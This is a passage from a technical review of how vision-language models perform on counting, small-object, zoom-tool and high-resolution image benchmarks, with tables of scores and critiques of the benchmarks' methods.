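| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% → 87% | 52% → 45% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% → 90% | 51% → 50% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% → 82% | 24% → 21% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7 | 66% → 79% | 25% → 32% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% → 66% | 12% → 12% | 4.0% |
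| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% → 76% | 22% → 19% | 3.4% |

The ranges are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's, for example, could lie between 6 and 50. But the best models of 2026 can count many more clear, separate objects than the others. Dense photographs remain hard for all of them, and even the two Gemini models fell to about 20% with 61 to 80 objects.

The only gain from tagging in the table that is clearly larger than chance is Qwen3-VL 32B's on photographs with few objects. Tagging often lowered accuracy for models that couldn't point precisely. GPT-5 mini's tags typically landed 40 pixels from the object in an image 1,000 pixels across, and its accuracy on dots fell from 48% to 18%. In dense photographs, the errors of models that could point well were mostly skipped objects, and these models rarely counted an object twice.

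Describing the count in words didn't help Gemini 3.7 Flash either, and lowered its reliable range from 150 dots to 80. In six of its 30 written answers about 80 or more dots, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions and added up its estimates for each, which gave the exact number only eight times. GeoScope split satellite images in a similar way, but kept splitting until each count was small.

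### Small objects in traffic, from the air and under water

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares small objects across three settings. Each object covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32 × 32 square. The benchmark has 18,204 four-option questions about 3,034 images. The questions are divided equally among six tasks, such as counting the objects or naming the topmost one.

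| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Best of 15 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 61.2% | 65.6% (VLM-R1) | 84.9% |
| Aerial | 56.9% | 58.6% (InternVL3.5 14B) | 82.7% |
| Underwater | 59.4% | 63.7% (Qwen3-VL 8B) | 78.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the models, 59%, compared with 82.5% for people. Its averages for the three settings were only four points apart, but its scores on the six driving tasks ranged from 45% to 87%. Rädsch and colleagues similarly found that the task mattered far more than the subject in everyday photographs. The result also fits the idea that small objects are difficult in any domain, not only in satellite images.

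One task probably makes the models look worse than they are. The model has to choose the coordinates of the small objects inside a red rectangle. In driving scenes, people got every question right, GPT-5.2 got 46%, and most other models scored close to chance. But Qwen2.5-VL 3B got 87%, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL 8B got 25%. The older model is unlikely to see so much better. The two models express coordinates on different scales, so the format of the options probably suited only one of them.

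GPT-5.2 scored 87% at counting objects of a named type in driving scenes, compared with 81% for people. However, the human scores are rough. Those for driving are all multiples of 1/21, so each evidently comes from 21 questions, and one more correct answer would add almost five points.

The benchmark compares settings and tasks, but not large objects with small ones. Han and colleagues shrank many of the underwater photographs until the animals were small enough to qualify. Asking the same questions at both sizes, as Deng and colleagues did with drone photographs, would show how much of the error is due to size.

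Training had little effect. With 11,226 examples available for the three settings, Qwen3-VL 2B's score rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the image collection. A version trained only on underwater scenes gained 0.6 points on driving scenes. These gains are too small to tell whether a model can learn a general skill with small objects.

### How a zoom tool works

A model can get more pixels on a small object by zooming in. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomLynx*, trained the small open model Qwen3-VL 4B to do this with a single tool:

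1. The model receives the whole image, the question and a description of the tool.
2. If it needs more detail, it writes a request with four numbers from 0 to 1,000, which give the edges of a box relative to the image.
3. A program cuts this box out of the image, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new picture.
4. The model answers, zooms again, or replies that the evidence isn't sufficient. It can zoom at most three times.

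In one example, a model was asked how many arches a bridge had. The researchers forced a first crop that showed only water. The model then chose a different box, found the bridge and counted six arches. Other systems allow longer searches. In a log from *OpenVLHarness* (2026), the eighth step zooms in on the rightmost bottles in a picture, and the ninth narrows the view to a single can.

Cropping a large image preserves detail that shrinking would lose. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, calculate that a detail 50 pixels wide in a 45-million-pixel photograph shrinks to about 15 pixels in Claude Haiku 5.5, but keeps all 50 in a tight crop.

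V\* and HR-Bench, two of the datasets in *HRScene*, measure this ability. HR-Bench has an 8K version and a 4K version, which crops the 8K images around the relevant objects. The table shows scores from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Zoom | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes 7B (2025) | Trained | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Mini-o3 7B (2025) | Trained | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.3% |
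| Qwen3-VL 4B (2025) | None | 80.6% | 68.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (2025) | Untrained | 80.1% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
| ZoomLynx 4B (2026) | Trained | 94.8% | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | None | 87.4% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | None | 89.0% | 88.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | None | 92.2% | 91.1% | 81.8% |

The 2024 and early 2025 models tested in *HRScene* averaged 59% on V\* and 52% on a mixture of the two HR-Bench versions. The samples differ, but the improvement is large, and scores on V\* can't rise much further.

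The two versions of HR-Bench show the same objects with more or less of their surroundings. GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points lower on the larger images, and Qwen3.8-Max scored nine points lower. Even for strong models, some errors therefore come from having to find the object, or from the extra shrinking that a larger image requires.

Giving Qwen3-VL 4B a zoom tool without training raised its scores on HR-Bench by about eight points but didn't help on V\*. Training improved the model's search as well as its answers. On the researchers' own test set, its first crop contained all the relevant evidence 47% of the time before training and about 71% after. The untrained model zoomed in for 75% of the questions it could have answered from the whole image, compared with 28% for the trained model. When the researchers forced a bad first crop, the untrained model found the evidence and answered correctly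 in 41% of cases, and the trained versions did so in 56–57%.

Each zoomed-in crop takes extra processing, so *VisLens* (2026) reports the time per question along with accuracy. ZoomLynx's tool can also sharpen a crop artificially, which may add details that were never in the photograph. The program therefore returns the unsharpened crop too.

### Zooming in and still guessing

A model's correct answer about a small object may come from the context rather than the object itself. Lin and colleagues tested this with three versions of a street photograph, identical except that a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Without a zoom tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered "smartphone" every time. People who hold up a small device like that are usually taking a photograph, so "smartphone" is a sensible guess, and an ordinary benchmark with only the original picture would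 count it as correct.

Zooming didn't always solve the problem. DeepEyes cropped the image around the whole remote, then wrote that the enlarged picture confirmed it was a smartphone. Given the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote", so the crop had enough detail for the model to recognise the object. In the original conversation, the wider scene seems to have overridden that detail, much as a misleading prompt overrode the brain scans for GPT-5.4.

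Lin and colleagues built 762 such sets for testing. The object covers a median of 0.0075% of the photograph, which in an image of 45 million pixels is a square about 58 pixels wide. A model gets credit only if it answers every version of the photograph correctly. If it ignores the object, its answers follow the same probabilities for all three versions. The probabilities of the three correct answers then add up to at most 1, and their product is largest when each is 1/3:

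highest possible score without looking at the object = (1/3)³ = 1/27 ≈ 3.7%

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each correct answer separately, solved 59.3% of the sets. Increasing the reward for a correct answer when the model also answered the other versions correctly raised this to 63.3%. More than a third of the sets remained unsolved, so the high scores on V\* may partly reflect good guesses.

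### The same picture in different places

Besides its real images, *HRScene* has two synthetic tests of whether a model uses all parts of a large image equally well. For one, Zhang and colleagues took 500 pictures with everyday questions and surrounded each picture with blank white squares of the same size, in grids of up to 10 × 10. They moved the picture from cell to cell and repeated the question.

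The white squares add nothing to understand, but the picture now fills only a hundredth of the canvas. If the software shrinks the canvas to 2,000 pixels a side, the picture is left with 200. A lower average score can therefore come from shrinking alone. Differences between cells need another explanation, because the picture is equally large in each. Zhang and colleagues measure them as follows:

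regional divergence = accuracy in the best cell − average accuracy over all cells

GPT-4o mini scored 66.6% in its best cell of the 10 × 10 grid and 32.9% on average, so its regional divergence is 33.7 points. Placing the picture in a random cell would, on average, give about half the accuracy of the best cell.

| Model | Picture alone | Average in the 10 × 10 grid | Regional divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
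| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84.1% | 84.6% | 9.6 |
| InternVL2 40B | 84.5% | 75.0% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 32.9% | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 72.1% | 24.0% | 23.3 |

Qwen2-VL 72B, which accepts images at their native resolution, lost nothing on average. Some of its 9.6-point divergence is due to chance, because the best of 100 cells will always score above the average. If every cell had all 500 questions, chance could account for about four of those points, but for only a small part of GPT-4o mini's 33.7. Not all the published figures are reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average of 63.9% and divergence of 39.9 points would put its best cell at almost 104%.

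The weak cells differed from model to model. Tiling may be one reason, since the border between two tiles can cut through the picture in some cells and not in others. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi and colleagues found that some newer models, from 2025, also located objects less accurately in certain parts of the image.

### The drop in the middle

In the other synthetic test, similar pictures fill the rest of the grid. The model receives a caption and has to give the row and column of the matching picture. Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the distance from the top left corner, counted in steps down and across:

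distance = (row − 1) + (column − 1)

Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was high at short distances, much lower at medium ones and higher again at the longest. The drop was deeper in larger grids. Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to the way language models overlook information in the middle of a long text.

On this measure, though, cells at a medium distance can be far from the centre of the image. In a 10 × 10 grid, the top right and bottom left corners both have a distance of 9, the same as some cells at the centre. The curve therefore can't show whether models overlook the centre.

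The task also requires the model to name a position, which is easier at the ends of the grid. For the top left cell, it doesn't have to count any rows or columns. When Zhang and colleagues added gaps and printed an index for each picture, Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy on the largest grid rose from 3% to 19%. An index doesn't make a picture easier to recognise, so a good part of the difficulty was working out the row and column.

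### Shrinking an image on purpose

Larger images don't always make a model more accurate. Zhang and colleagues resized the driving scenes and the HR-Bench photographs to between 90% and 10% of their original size and tested Qwen2-VL 7B on each version. Accuracy was highest at a size of 1,840 pixels for the driving scenes and 3,628 for HR-Bench. Their explanation is that a larger image shows finer detail but gives the model more patches to combine into a whole.

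The best image size differed between the two datasets, but shrinking images to about 70% of their original side length may have worked best for both. A driving scene measures 5,760 × 1,200 pixels, the same area as a square with sides of 2,629 pixels, and the best size of 1,840 is 70% of that. For HR-Bench, the best size of 3,628 is about 72% of the average side length calculated in the same way. Testing one set of photographs taken at several resolutions would show whether the best size depends on the questions or only on the size of the original.

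### Overall impressions and chains of steps

Zhang and colleagues linked the easy categories to global understanding, but questions about a whole image can require very different abilities. Recognising a Baroque painting takes an overall impression, and many parts of the canvas support the same answer, whereas finding a farm on the border between two regions of a map takes a chain of steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

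Suppose a model reads any single part of an image correctly 70% of the time. If nine parts all indicate the same style and the model goes with the majority, it will be right 90% of the time. If a question has five steps that must all be correct, it will be right 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. The same quality of perception can therefore make a model look strong on global tasks that combine redundant evidence and weak on those that require every step to be correct.

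A low score on a task with several steps doesn't prove that a model has trouble combining information. Researchers also have to test each step separately and use those results to work out what score to expect on the full task. Otsubo and colleagues' video benchmark lets them compare the expected and actual scores, and GPT-6 Astra did have trouble combining time and place.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) divides global reasoning into three abilities. The first is comparing two objects whose differences are hard to put into words, such as two faces. The second is searching an image by following clues, each of which determines where to look next. The third is tracing a line from one end to the other, which a model can't easily do by describing the line in words.

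Benchmarks with human scores show that these tasks are hard. Gemini 3 Pro scored close to the average annotator at matching street photographs to directions on a map, but trailed an expert by 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed people by 47 points on *FRIEDA*'s map questions. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The dot-counting results suggest that the strongest models can combine evidence from a whole image when each part is easy to see. To give the exact count for 150 dots 80% of the time, a model has to handle each dot correctly about 99.85% of the time, assuming independent errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this, using a median of about 3,100 hidden reasoning tokens per answer for 150 dots, compared with 480 overall. It also gave the same total about as often when it tagged the dots in reverse order as when it repeated the original order. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite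 gave the same total on 65% of the pictures when repeating the order but on only 44% when reversing it, so its count depended partly on where it started.
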